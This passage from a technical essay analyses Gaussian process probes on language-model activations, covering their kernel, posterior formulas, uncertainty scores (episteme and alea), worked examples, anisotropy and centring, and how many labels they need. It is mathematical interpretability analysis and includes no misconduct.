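Both functions now have Gaussian priors and Gaussian readings, so the regression formulas from the first section apply to each. Let k(a) be the column of kernel values between a new activation a and the N labelled ones. Let y_α and y_β be the lists of readings, K_α the matrix K with the noise variances of y_α added along its diagonal, and K_β the same for y_β. The posterior of f = f_α − f_β at a is Gaussian with

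mean: m(a) = k(a)ᵀ [ K_α⁻¹(y_α − μ) − K_β⁻¹(y_β − μ) ]

variance: V(a) = 2k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K_α⁻¹ + K_β⁻¹) k(a).

These expressions are exact for the artificial readings. The only approximation is in converting labels into readings, and the method needs no iteration.

In plain GP regression, the posterior variance depends only on where the training points lie. In GPP it also depends on the labels, because the noise depends on them. Suppose two labels fall on the same activation, with ε = 0.1 and s = 5. The latent variance there is 0.89 if the labels agree but only 0.31 if they disagree, because f_α and f_β then each receive one precise reading. When the labels disagree, the probe gives a probability of 0.50 with a narrow spread, which is appropriate for a fuzzy concept.

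### The kernel

The kernel has to satisfy k(a, a) = v at every activation, since the prior is the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues use a scaled cosine similarity:

k(a, a′) = v (a·a′ + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖a′‖² + 1)).

Adding 1 is equivalent to appending a 1 to each activation, which gives the classifiers a bias. Apart from the factor v, the kernel is the cosine of the angle between the two extended vectors, so every latent function is linear in the normalised activation. The published paper prints ‖a‖ where k(a, a) = v requires ‖a‖², and its formula for the judged probability has a minus sign in the denominator where the logistic curve has a plus.

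With this kernel, ε and s are the only settings. GPP has no training loop, so there is no stopping time to choose and the probe's confidence does not grow with training time.

Someone still has to choose the two values. Many GP users choose settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. Milios and colleagues show that this fails for ε, which they call α_ε. A larger ε brings the transformed readings of the two classes closer together, so a zero-mean GP fits them more easily whether or not the classifier improves. They found no single best value across datasets, so they used the cross-entropy on the training data to choose among values from 0.001 to 0.1. That worked with thousands of labels, but using it to set s on a handful would recreate the problem of unpenalised linear probes. If the training set is one positive label,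 the probability at that activation is 0.88 with s = 1, 0.98 with s = 5 and 0.999 with s = 100, so increasing s always lowers the training loss.

### Judged probability, episteme and alea

For each activation, m(a) and V(a) determine the distribution of g(a) = σ(f(a)). Wang and colleagues summarise this distribution with three numbers. The first is its mean, the judged probability, which the averaging formula for linear probes approximates well.

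Episteme is their measure of how much evidence the probe has. It is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a), where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The change of variables from f to g gives

H[g(a)] = ½ ln(2πe V(a)) − m(a) − 2E[ln(1 + e^(−f(a)))],

and episteme is −H[g(a)]. The uniform distribution has entropy 0, the highest possible value on the interval from 0 to 1, so episteme is never negative. It has no upper limit, because g(a) can become as concentrated as one likes. Wang and colleagues put it as "ignorance has a limit, but knowledge has no limit".

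Alea measures how fuzzy the label is. For a known probability g, the entropy of the label is −g ln g − (1 − g) ln(1 − g), which is 0 when g is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when g is 0.5. Alea is the average of this entropy over the distribution of g(a). If every plausible classifier gives 0.5, alea is 0.69. If half give nearly 0 and the other half nearly 1, alea is close to 0, although the judged probability is 0.5 in both cases.

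### One positive label

Take ε = 0.1, s = 5 and a single positive label at a₁. Let ρ = k(a, a₁)/v be the similarity between a new activation a and the labelled one, which is 1 for an identical activation and 0 for an unrelated one.

The reading of f_α lies 1.54 − (−3.50) = 5.04 above its prior mean. The regression formula multiplies this by ρv/(v + v₊) = 0.93ρ, which raises f_α by 4.69ρ. The reading of f_β equals the prior mean and changes nothing. So

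m(a) = 4.69ρ.

The reading of f_α lowers its variance by ρ²v²/(v + v₊) = 2.23ρ², and the reading of f_β lowers its variance by ρ²v²/(2v) = 1.20ρ². Starting from a total of 4.80,

V(a) = 4.80 − 3.43ρ².

| Similarity ρ | Latent mean | Latent variance | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 3.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 3.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
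| 0 | 0 | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The bottom row is the prior. We can't learn anything about the concept from its alea of 0.44, because the only label is irrelevant to that activation. Alea indicates how fuzzy the concept is only when there is enough evidence.

The top row shows how strong the artificial readings are. At the labelled activation, an exact GP classifier with the same latent prior gives 0.71, while GPP gives 0.98. Part of the gap comes from counting the label five times, but even with s = 1 GPP gives 0.88. The rest comes from replacing a logistic factor, which only makes negative values of f unlikely, with a reading that pulls f towards a particular positive value. GPP therefore models the meaning of a label differently from the standard classifier, as well as being faster to compute. Neither 0.71 nor 0.98 is right in general, because how often a second input so similar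 to the first has the same label depends on the concept and the network.

The readings also fail to reproduce the Beta distribution that Wang and colleagues aim for. The log-normal match to Beta(5.1, 0.1) gives f a variance of 2.58, but the posterior variance at a₁ is only 1.37. The readings already include the prior, and the GP formulas apply it a second time. This makes the spread too small, though it hardly changes the judged probability. Milios and colleagues likewise noticed that their method produced a narrower distribution of classifiers than variational GP classification.

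### What the olive scores measure

Episteme is an imperfect measure of evidence. It rises as the new activation gets closer to the labelled one, as the table shows, but it also rises when the latent mean moves away from zero, because the logistic curve maps large latent values to probabilities close together near 0 or 1. At a fixed latent variance of 3, episteme is 0.01 if the latent mean is 0 and about 1.6 if the mean is 3.3, even though the uncertainty about f is the same in both cases.

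In the olive example, the reported episteme was 2.3 for "fruit" and 0.49 for "blicket", but the 0.49 cannot follow from the published definition. The judged probability for "blicket" was 0.91. The maximum entropy for a distribution between 0 and 1 with that mean is −1.41, reached by a truncated exponential, so the episteme for "blicket" should be at least 1.41. Wang and colleagues also report an alea of 0.63 for "fruit" and 0.22 for "blicket". Under GPP's Gaussian posterior, these values and the judged probabilities determine the latent mean and variance, which imply an episteme of about 0.45 for "fruit" and 1.6 for "blicket", the reverse of the published order. Either the table contains an error or its scores come from a different calculation.

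The latent variances behind these numbers are about 0.5 for "fruit" and 3 for "blicket", so the latent variance does rank the unfamiliar concept as more uncertain. Depeweg and colleagues (2018), whom Wang and colleagues cite, use a measure for Bayesian neural networks that gives the same order. It subtracts alea from the entropy of a label with the judged probability, which leaves the part that comes from disagreement among the plausible classifiers. This part is 0.05 for "fruit" and 0.08 for "blicket".

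Wang and colleagues use the latent variance instead of episteme to detect unfamiliar inputs. They chose it for speed, and add that it is less sensitive to the choice of prior. The documentation for their code library, Google Research's *GPax*, also recommends it for this. The olive figures are another reason to prefer it.

### Rabbits and a dog

Wang and colleagues also show how the numbers change as labels are added. They use CoCa, a model trained on images and text, and the query is a photograph of a rabbit. With one other rabbit as a positive example, the judged probability is 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowers it to 0.60. Adding a photograph of another rabbit as a positive example raises it again, but labelling that photograph negative instead lowers it to 0.37. Episteme rises as examples are added, whether the probability goes up or down.

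With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the figure of 0.96 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.9 between the two rabbits. To see why one dog has such a large effect, let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the query's similarities to a positive and a negative example, and c the similarity between those two examples. The posterior formula then reduces to

m(a) = 5.04 (2 + c)(ρ₊ − ρ₋) / (2.15 − c²).

The latent mean depends only on the difference between the query's similarities to the two examples. If the similarities are equal, the mean is zero and the judged probability is 0.50, however close the query is to the examples.

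A simple arrangement comes near to all the published figures. Suppose that all the rabbits have a similarity of 0.90 to one another and 0.85 to the dog:

| Labelled examples | GPP under this assumption | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit positive | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| rabbit positive, dog negative | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| two rabbits positive, dog negative | 0.78 | higher than 0.60 |
| one rabbit positive, one rabbit and the dog negative | 0.34 | 0.37 |

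Under the same assumption, the dog would have received a judged probability of 0.95 before anyone labelled it. The initial 0.96 therefore reflects the high overall similarity between the activations and the choice to give each label a strength of 5. It is not evidence that the probe has found a direction that separates rabbits from other animals. The probe responds to the features that distinguish a rabbit from a dog only after it is given a negative example to contrast with the positive one.

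### Computing cost

The slowest step in fitting is solving the equations with K_α and K_β. The usual method, Cholesky factorisation, takes about N³/3 arithmetic operations for each matrix, so doubling the number of labels makes fitting eight times slower. Each matrix takes about 2,700 operations with 20 labels and about 330 million with 1,000 labels, which a laptop can do in well under a second. With 100,000 labels, each matrix would take more than 300 trillion operations and, at 8 bytes per entry, 80 gigabytes of memory.

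With the cosine kernel, the posterior mean collapses into one weight vector, so computing m(a) for a new activation takes about as much computation as a linear probe. Computing the variance requires comparing the activation with every labelled one, plus about N² operations for each matrix. With 20 labelled activations of 8,192 entries each, the comparisons take about 164,000 multiplications, which is roughly 20 times as many as a linear probe but very few compared with running the language model.

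Sparse approximations reduce the computation needed for large datasets. They summarise the training set with a smaller number M of representative inputs, called inducing points, and predictions depend on the training data only through these points. Fitting then takes time proportional to NM² instead of N³. Milios and colleagues used 200 to 500 inducing points, usually chosen by clustering the training inputs, for datasets with about 11,000 to 4 million training examples. On the three datasets where they tried more inducing points, the error rate fell. Using too few can lose detail, including isolated examples that show which regions the training data covers.

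*Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios and colleagues, 2018) reports that its method is orders of magnitude faster than variational GP classification. A referee objected in the NIPS reviews that the sparse versions of both methods have the same main computation, factorising an M × M matrix. The variational method has extra parameters but can fit them on small batches of data, while the Dirichlet-based method goes through the whole dataset at every step. The paper's code, *Dirichlet-based GP Classification* by Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, includes scripts for comparing the method with variational training on batches of 200 and 1,000.

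That dispute concerns large datasets. A probe with 20 or even 500 labels is small enough for any of the standard approximations, and Nickisch and Rasmussen were able to run MCMC on problems of that size. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer GPP's artificial readings when labels are scarce. GPP's practical advantages in that case are that its formulas are short and nothing has to converge.

The evidence on accuracy doesn't clearly favour the artificial readings either. Wang and colleagues describe Dirichlet-based GPs as equal to or better than the classic approximations. But Milios and colleagues, who proposed the method, found that although it was well calibrated without Platt scaling, its performance tended to lie between those of variational GP classification and regression on the raw labels. They tested it on tabular datasets with thousands of labels and at most 54 features, where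 the data can correct a poor prior. Wang and colleagues compared GPP's probes with linear probes, support vector machines and ensembles of linear probes, but not with a GP classifier that uses the same kernel and expectation propagation. Such a comparison would separate the benefit of averaging over classifiers from the effect of GPP's unusually strong labels.

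## What the kernel assumes, and whether the probe is non-parametric

With its cosine kernel, GPP is a Bayesian version of the linear probe. It has one weight per activation entry plus a bias, so it is parametric. Other kernels would let the probe detect concepts that no linear probe can, though the gain may be small when activations have thousands of dimensions. With few labels, a bigger problem is that language model activations often point in similar directions, which makes the cosine kernel treat unrelated inputs as near-duplicates.

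### The cosine kernel as a prior on weights

Append a 1 to the activation and divide by the length of the result:

u(a) = (a, 1) / √(‖a‖² + 1).

GPP's kernel is then k(a, a′) = v u(a)·u(a′). Now consider a linear function of u(a) with random weights,

f_α(a) = μ + √v W·u(a), where the d + 1 entries of W are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

The values of f_α at any finite set of activations are weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their mean is μ, and the covariance between f_α(a) and f_α(a′) is v u(a)ᵀ E[WWᵀ] u(a′) = v u(a)·u(a′), which is the kernel. A mean and a kernel specify a GP completely, so this random linear function has the same distribution as GPP's latent function. The same is true of f_β. The difference between f_α and f_β is f(a) = w·u(a), and each weight in w has a prior variance of 2v, or 4.80 when ε = 0.1.

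Wang and colleagues state this equivalence and also derive the posterior distribution of the weights, from which one can sample whole classifiers. For a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, the only reason to keep the labelled activations, as the GP formulas do, is that 20 activations take less space than the covariance matrix of 8,193 weights. With many labels, working with the weights takes less computation and memory. For 100,000 labels, it takes about 7 trillion multiplications and half a gigabyte, a small fraction of what the GP formulas need.

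The yes-or-no boundary is also a hyperplane in the original activation space, as it is for a linear probe. The judged probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the posterior mean of f is positive, and dividing by √(‖a‖² + 1) does not change the sign of that mean. The normalisation does change the confidence. Doubling a long activation doubles its weighted sum in an ordinary linear probe but hardly affects f.

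Logistic regression on u(a) with an L2 penalty of λ = 1/(4.80 N) is a precise baseline for testing GPP, because it uses the same prior by the formula λ = 1/(N v₀). For 20 labels, λ is about 0.01. Both probes are linear and equally regularised, so any difference between them must come from averaging over classifiers or from GPP's artificial readings.

The prior gives every direction of u(a) the same weight variance, which favours concepts stored in directions where activations vary more. A direction with 30% of the variation in activations contributes about 30% of the prior variation in f between inputs. A direction with 0.1% contributes only about 0.1%, so if the network stores a concept there, the probe needs more labels before it relies on that direction.

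The bias accounts for very little of the prior variance. Wang and colleagues include it because a neuron in the network's next layer also computes a weighted sum plus a bias, and they treat such neurons as samples from the same distribution of classifiers. But normalisation shrinks the appended 1 along with the activation vector, so the bias's share of the prior variance is 1/(‖a‖² + 1). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average activation vector in Gemma-2 has a length of 25 in the first layer and 424 in the last. At a length of 25, the bias has less than 0.2% of the prior variance.

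### A concept that no linear probe can read

Suppose an assistant's reply counts as a mistake if it refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. Let the first entry of the activation be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the second be 1 for a refusal and −1 for compliance. The concept is positive at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and negative at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a pattern called exclusive-or. A linear probe with bias b gives scores that add up to 2b at the two positive points and also at the two negative points. It can't classify all four points correctly, because 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

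GPP's outputs for this concept are misleading. By symmetry, its latent mean is zero everywhere, so the judged probability is 0.50 for every input. With 25 labels on each corner, the latent variance at the corners falls from 4.80 to 0.06 and alea reaches its maximum of 0.69. A thoroughly studied but fuzzy concept would be expected to produce the same outputs, but here the activation determines every label. GPP's uncertainty measures rely on the assumption that the concept is linear in u(a), so they cannot distinguish a fuzzy concept from a non-linear one.

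The radial basis function (RBF) kernel removes this restriction:

k(a, a′) = v exp( −‖a − a′‖² / (2ℓ²) ).

The length-scale ℓ sets how far a label's influence reaches. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have almost the same latent value, and inputs much further apart have unrelated ones. With ℓ = 1, one label on each corner and GPP's usual settings, the judged probability is 0.96 at the positive corners and 0.04 at the negative ones. Four labels are too few to show that the concept is an exclusive-or, and the probe would have fitted any other labelling of the corners equally well. It generalises only to inputs near a labelled corner.

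*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between the kernels in terms of weights. Any GP is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on some list of features, with one weight per feature. A linear kernel has d + 1 features, where d is the number of entries in the activation vector. The RBF kernel and the Matérn kernels, which resemble the RBF but allow rougher functions, have infinitely many, so the function can gain detail indefinitely as data accumulate. A GP probe with any of these infinite-feature kernels is non-parametric in the usual sense. Polynomial kernels have more features than a linear kernel, but finitely many. Squaring the cosine kernel adds the products of pairs of entries, which is enough to represent an exclusive-or but requires about 8.4 million weights for 4,096 entries.

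A linear probe can also read an exclusive-or if the network has already computed it. If a third entry of the activation held the product of the first two, a single negative weight on that entry would separate the classes.

### Why the gain may be small in thousands of dimensions

If two activations each have d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1, their squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). When d = 2, the standard deviation equals the mean. When d = 8,192, the mean is 16,384 and the standard deviation is only 256, so nearly all pairs of inputs are about equally far apart.

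The length-scale has to match this distance. With ℓ = 1, the kernel value for a typical pair is v·e^(−8192), which is effectively zero, so a label gives no information about any other input. If ℓ is much larger than √d, all kernel values are close to v and the latent function is nearly constant. With ℓ = √d, the typical value is v·e^(−1), or about 0.37v, in any dimension.

This problem first arose in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to decide where to evaluate a function next when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, scaled the prior on the length-scale with the number of dimensions, d. With that change alone, the standard method clearly outperformed specialised ones on several high-dimensional tasks. *BO-Arena* (2026) describes scaling with √d as arguably the simplest solution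 so far.

Scaling keeps the kernel usable, but makes it almost linear. Doumont and colleagues expand the RBF kernel for vectors of length 1 as a power series in their cosine c. With ℓ = 1 and v = 1,

e^(c − 1) = 0.368 + 0.368c + 0.184c² + 0.061c³ + …

Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine c of about 1/64 in size, which makes the quadratic term 128 times smaller than the linear one. The non-linear terms matter only when an input is compared with itself, where c = 1 and they add up to 0.264.

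El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved a general version of this for kernels that are smooth functions of ‖a − a′‖²/d. As the number of examples n and the dimension d grow at comparable rates, the kernel matrix approaches the sum of a constant, a linear term in the inner products, terms that depend only on the vector lengths, and a multiple of the identity matrix. The proof uses a Taylor expansion around the typical distance, and its hardest step is showing that the n² small second-order errors do not add up to something large. For an RBF kernel with ℓ = √d and unit-variance entries, the multiple of the identity is again 0.264.

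Adding a multiple of the identity has the same effect on the GP formulas as adding noise to every label. The theorem describes the kernel matrix, not predictions, but it suggests that an RBF probe in this regime behaves like a linear probe with noisier labels. The non-linear part of its prior gives each input some variance that labels on other inputs can't reduce. The kernel needs to be smooth only near the typical distance, so the result also covers Matérn kernels. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (Do and Vu, 2012) shows that under much weaker smoothness conditions, the eigenvalues still behave as if the kernel were linear.

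Suppose we hide the two entries of the exclusive-or among 4,094 entries of unrelated noise and set ℓ to 64. With only the two entries, a positive corner had an average similarity of 0.51 to its own class and 0.14 to the other. Now the two averages differ by about one part in 8 million, while noise makes individual similarities vary by about 2%. A kernel with a separate length-scale for each entry could ignore the noise, but someone would have to choose 4,096 length-scales. Learning arbitrary products of entries takes closer to d² examples than d. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) studies kernel matrices in that regime, where n grows as a power of d.

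It is doubtful that real activations meet the conditions of El Karoui's theorem, which assumes that no single direction has a large share of the total variance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured activations for 169 combinations of demographic traits in a 32-layer language model. Three directions accounted for 31%, 20% and 12% of the variance around their mean. If those activations were Gaussian, the standard deviation of their squared distances would be at least 55% of the average, compared with 1.6% for vectors of 8,192 independent entries. An RBF kernel could be substantially non-linear on such data. El Karoui recommends plotting histograms of the squared lengths and of the inner products, which requires no labels. Unless the squared lengths cluster around one value and the inner products around zero, the theorem is unlikely to be informative.

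Experiments with Bayesian optimisation give mixed evidence about linear kernels. Doumont and colleagues mapped inputs onto a sphere, which makes a linear kernel depend on cosine similarity much as GPP's does. With 1,000 evaluations, this kernel matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, and adding polynomial terms up to the fifth order made almost no difference. But when they trained on 400 points spread over the whole space and predicted another 100, the RBF kernel was generally more accurate. The linear kernel was as accurate only on points that the optimiser had chosen. Doumont and colleagues suggest that these points lie close together, where almost any smooth function is approximately linear. No optimiser chooses a probe's inputs, so the test on spread-out points, which favours the RBF kernel, is more relevant to probing.

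### Choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood

The standard way to choose the length-scale ℓ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. This discourages overfitting. Ten labels can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and the probabilities of these patterns add up to 1 for any ℓ. A very flexible prior spreads that probability thinly over all the patterns, so the observed pattern gets little of it.

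With ten labels the criterion has little to work with. Take five positives and five negatives that are all equally far apart, as unrelated inputs nearly are in high dimensions, and a latent prior variance of 4.80. With the Gaussian curve Φ in place of the logistic one, the marginal likelihood is:

| Length-scale | Similarity of any two inputs | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| far below √d | 0 | 0.00098 |
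| √d | 0.37 | 0.00056 |
| 2√d | 0.78 | 0.00036 |
| far above √d | 1 | 0.00027 |

Varying the length-scale over its whole range changes the result by a factor of less than four. Someone who considered √d twice as plausible as a very short length-scale before seeing the labels would still prefer √d afterwards. The maximum is also in the wrong place, at a very short length-scale, where no label affects the prediction for any other input. A strong concept does not help much. If positives and negatives lie ten standard deviations apart along one of 4,096 directions, the squared distance between a positive and a negative rises by only 1.2%, and the figures in the table hardly change.

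Numerical function values each carry more information than a yes-or-no label, but they too can leave the length-scale uncertain. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fitted length-scales to such values by maximum likelihood, and the estimates varied widely on problems with 888 and 6,392 dimensions. On the same problems, a search that started from a fixed length-scale of 0.69 never moved away from it. Starting from a value proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions, avoided this failure.

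One can choose the kernel's settings without using the ten labels. A common default sets ℓ to the median distance between unlabelled activations, which grows with √d automatically. One could also choose the settings on other concepts with plentiful labels, as long as the activations come from the same layer of the same model.

### The kernel comparison in GroVE

*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025) compares four kernels on the outputs of a pre-trained network. Its method, GroVE, adds uncertainty estimates to CLIP and BLIP, two models that represent images and captions as vectors in a shared space. GroVE learns one point in a low-dimensional space for each image-caption pair. One GP maps this point to the image vector, and another maps it to the caption vector.

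They used the variance of the GPs to predict when the search for a matching caption or image would fail. Their score multiplies two measures: how consistently the success rate falls as the stated uncertainty rises, and how closely the decline follows a straight line. A perfect score is 1. The datasets were COCO, with everyday scenes, and CUB, with photographs of birds:

| Kernel | COCO, image to text | CUB, image to text | COCO, text to image | CUB, text to image |
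|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Matérn, rougher (ν = 1.5) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Matérn, smoother (ν = 2.5) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Cosine | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The RBF kernel was clearly best in three columns and level with the rougher Matérn kernel in the fourth. This is weak evidence about probes, because GroVE's kernel acts on learned points rather than on the 512-entry CLIP vectors. These points have only 5 dimensions for COCO and 10 for CUB, so distances do not concentrate, and training moves the points to suit the kernel. A cosine kernel is at a particular disadvantage, since a linear function of a 5-dimensional point has only five weights to produce each entry of a CLIP vector. The comparison does suggest that an RBF probe could be useful if the activations are first reduced to a few dimensions, though the reduction could discard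 the direction that carries the concept.

### When all activations look alike

Suppose that every activation is the sum of a large vector h, the same for all inputs, and a smaller part that depends on the input. If the smaller parts of two inputs are unrelated, the cosine of the angle between their activations is about

‖h‖² / (‖h‖² + ‖rest‖²).

This is 0.9 when h is three times as long as the rest. The term w·h is the same for every input, so 90% of the prior variance of f goes to a common offset and only 10% to differences between inputs. Under this prior, the concept is very likely to be either true of almost everything or false of almost everything, and a single positive label is enough to suggest the former. By the formulas for one positive label, an unrelated input gets a judged probability of 0.96, almost as high as the 0.98 at the labelled activation. The latent variance at the unrelated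 input also falls from 4.80 to 2.0, even though the probe has no evidence about that input.

Centring subtracts the average activation, which removes h. The table below compares judged probabilities before and after centring. "Half similar" means a similarity of 0.95 before centring and 0.5 after. The two labelled examples are unrelated to each other.

| Labelled examples | New input | Raw activations | Centred |
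|---|---|---|---|
| one positive | unrelated | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| one positive | half similar to the positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| one positive, one negative | unrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one positive, one negative | half similar to the positive | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A negative label, such as the dog in Wang and colleagues' rabbit example, cancels the common offset, but the probe then separates inputs only weakly. The two new inputs are ranked the same with and without centring, so AUROC would not reveal the problem. An ordinary linear probe with an unpenalised bias avoids this problem because the bias can absorb w·h. An RBF kernel on unnormalised activations also avoids it because h cancels in the difference a − a′.

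Similarities around 0.9 are realistic for current language models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations in five model families. The average exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model and reached 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. It usually dropped sharply in the last two layers. The demographic activations in *Readable, Faithful, Used* had a median similarity of 0.90 at layer 17.

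The problem is milder in some models. *Attention Mean Fields* found that in Gemma-2's deeper layers, the average activations for individual tokens differ from their common centre by 0.6 to 0.7 times its length, which implies a similarity of about 0.7 between them. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found an average similarity of only 0.36 between cluster centres in Pythia-160m. The choice of vector within one model can matter even more. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a model that carries a running state instead of using attention. The average similarity was 0.9999 between the final internal states, but 0.45 between the model's outputs averaged over all tokens.

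Averaging over tokens can also make the problem worse. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that averaging preserves the vector that all tokens share, while the token-specific parts partly cancel. If single tokens have a similarity of 0.5 and their token-specific parts are independent, averages over 20 tokens have a similarity of 0.95, and averages over 100 tokens have a similarity of 0.99. The effect is smaller in real text because its tokens are related. But after one positive label, a cosine-kernel probe could give long messages higher probabilities than short ones regardless of their content.

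The average for centring should come from a large set of unlabelled activations similar to those the probe will be used on. A few labelled examples are not enough to estimate it, and subtracting the average of a single activation from itself leaves zero. Whitening also rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that whitening reduced the average similarity to between 0.001 and 0.040 in seven embedding models. Whitening requires even more unlabelled data than centring. If N labelled activations are whitened using only their own variation, and N is no larger than d, every pair has the same similarity of −1/(N − 1), and all information about which inputs resemble each other is lost.

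Whitening also changes which concepts the prior favours. A concept in a low-variance direction gets as much prior variance as any other, but so does every direction that contains only noise. Whitened activations come closer to satisfying El Karoui's assumptions, so an RBF kernel on them is likely to be closer to linear.

A low average similarity after centring does not prove that centring helped, because centred vectors always add up to zero. As *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) points out, this forces the average cosine of K vectors of equal length to −1/(K − 1), whatever the data. Tasks that use the similarities provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), regressions that predicted the similarities between language models' activations explained 59% of the variance with centring and 50% without. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring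 raised the correlation between the model's similarities and survey data from 0.19 to 0.30 across all demographic combinations, but lowered it within each of the three kinds of combination tested, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38. Neither experiment used a GP probe, and centring may affect different concepts differently.

In GPP, centring also removes most of the probe's bias. In raw activations, the shared vector h acts as the bias, because the appended 1 is too small to. Without h, the probe can barely represent that a concept is rare, and it gives unrelated inputs a probability of 0.50 even after many negative labels. Replacing the 1 with a larger constant would fix this. A constant equal to half the norm of a typical centred activation would give the bias a fifth of the prior variance. An unrelated input would then get a probability of 0.64 after one positive label.

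## Whether Gaussian process probes need fewer labels

In the one direct comparison so far, by Wang and colleagues, a Gaussian process probe needed about as many labels as a linear probe. There is a good argument that a prior lets a probe learn from far fewer labels than it has weights, but that argument also applies to a linear probe with an L2 penalty, which can have the same prior.

### Counting the unknowns

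Twenty labels may be enough for a Gaussian process probe, even though a linear probe on 4,096 entries has 4,097 weights. For this to work, inputs with high kernel similarity must usually have the same label, and positives and negatives must differ in directions along which activations vary strongly. Only a few unknowns then have to be estimated from the labels, because the prior already makes large contributions from the other directions unlikely.

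GP regression gives a way to count these unknowns. Let K be the kernel matrix of the N labelled activations, κ₁, …, κ_N its eigenvalues, y the list of readings and τ² their noise variance. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean at the labelled points is K(K + τ²I)⁻¹y. Along eigenvector i, this multiplies the readings by κᵢ/(κᵢ + τ²). Where the kernel allows much more variation than the noise, the factor is close to 1 and the posterior mean follows the readings. Where the kernel allows much less, the factor is close to 0 and the readings have almost no effect. The sum of the factors is the effective dimension:

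d_eff = Σ κᵢ / (κᵢ + τ²).

It cannot exceed the number of labels or the number of weights. The table shows its value for 100 labels when activations are Gaussian with 4,096 entries, the prior variance of f is 1, and τ² is 0.25.

| How the activations vary | Effective dimension | Prior variance left at a typical new input |
|---|---|---|
| equally in all directions | 80 | 98% |
| 90% in ten directions, 10% spread over the rest | 35 | 14% |
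| only in ten directions | 10 | 3% |

In the top row, nearly every label helps estimate a separate unknown and gives almost no information about other inputs. In the bottom row, 100 labels help estimate just ten unknowns. Real activations are probably closer to the middle row. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, for example, three directions accounted for 63% of the variance.

In the middle row, the number of labels needed also depends on where the concept lies. The posterior mean recovers half of the true weight after about 9 labels if the concept depends on one of the ten strong directions, but only after about 12,000 if it depends on one of the 4,086 weak ones. The effective dimension and the posterior variance are the same in both cases, because they depend on the activations and the noise but not on the labels. A probe for a concept in a weak direction would therefore give low uncertainty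 even when it had learned almost nothing about the concept.

A builder cannot use a small effective dimension to predict how many labels a given concept needs. Checkervarty found that concepts on the same network differed severalfold in the number of labels they needed, and found no property of the activations that predicted this number better than the concept's average did.

This argument is not specific to GPs. The same sum gives the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Adding this penalty to logistic regression suppresses the weak directions in a similar way.

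### Where the concept lies

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested how well a probe can detect a concept using only the directions in which activations vary most. They had Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, answer trivia questions, and appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. An example was positive if the word correctly described the answer. They then projected the 2,304-entry activations onto the k directions in which the training data varied most and retrained their probe, a small neural network. The table shows how much of the AUROC above 0.5 remained.

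| Directions kept | TriviaQA (training dataset) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | no significant signal |

On TriviaQA questions like those in the training data, 16 directions out of 2,304 carried most of the signal, as the argument requires. But on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the probe needed about 256. A prior that favours strong directions could therefore learn the TriviaQA part of the concept from few labels but need more to learn the part that carries over to PopQA, and testing on more TriviaQA questions would not reveal this.

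Bhandari and colleagues trained on about 643,000 examples, so their experiment finds the signal but doesn't measure how many labels a probe needs to find it. Their concept is also an exclusive-or of two facts, the answer's correctness and the appended word, and a linear probe can read it only if the model has already combined them. Across three models, the neural network probe's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the best linear probe's, which suggests that the models had combined the facts only in part. A non-linear kernel might therefore beat GPP's cosine kernel here, at least with plenty of labels. The neural network probe's advantage did not always carry over to new data. On PopQA with Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 0.573, while a linear probe that used the difference between the two class averages scored 0.672.

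### Averaging leaves the yes-or-no answers unchanged

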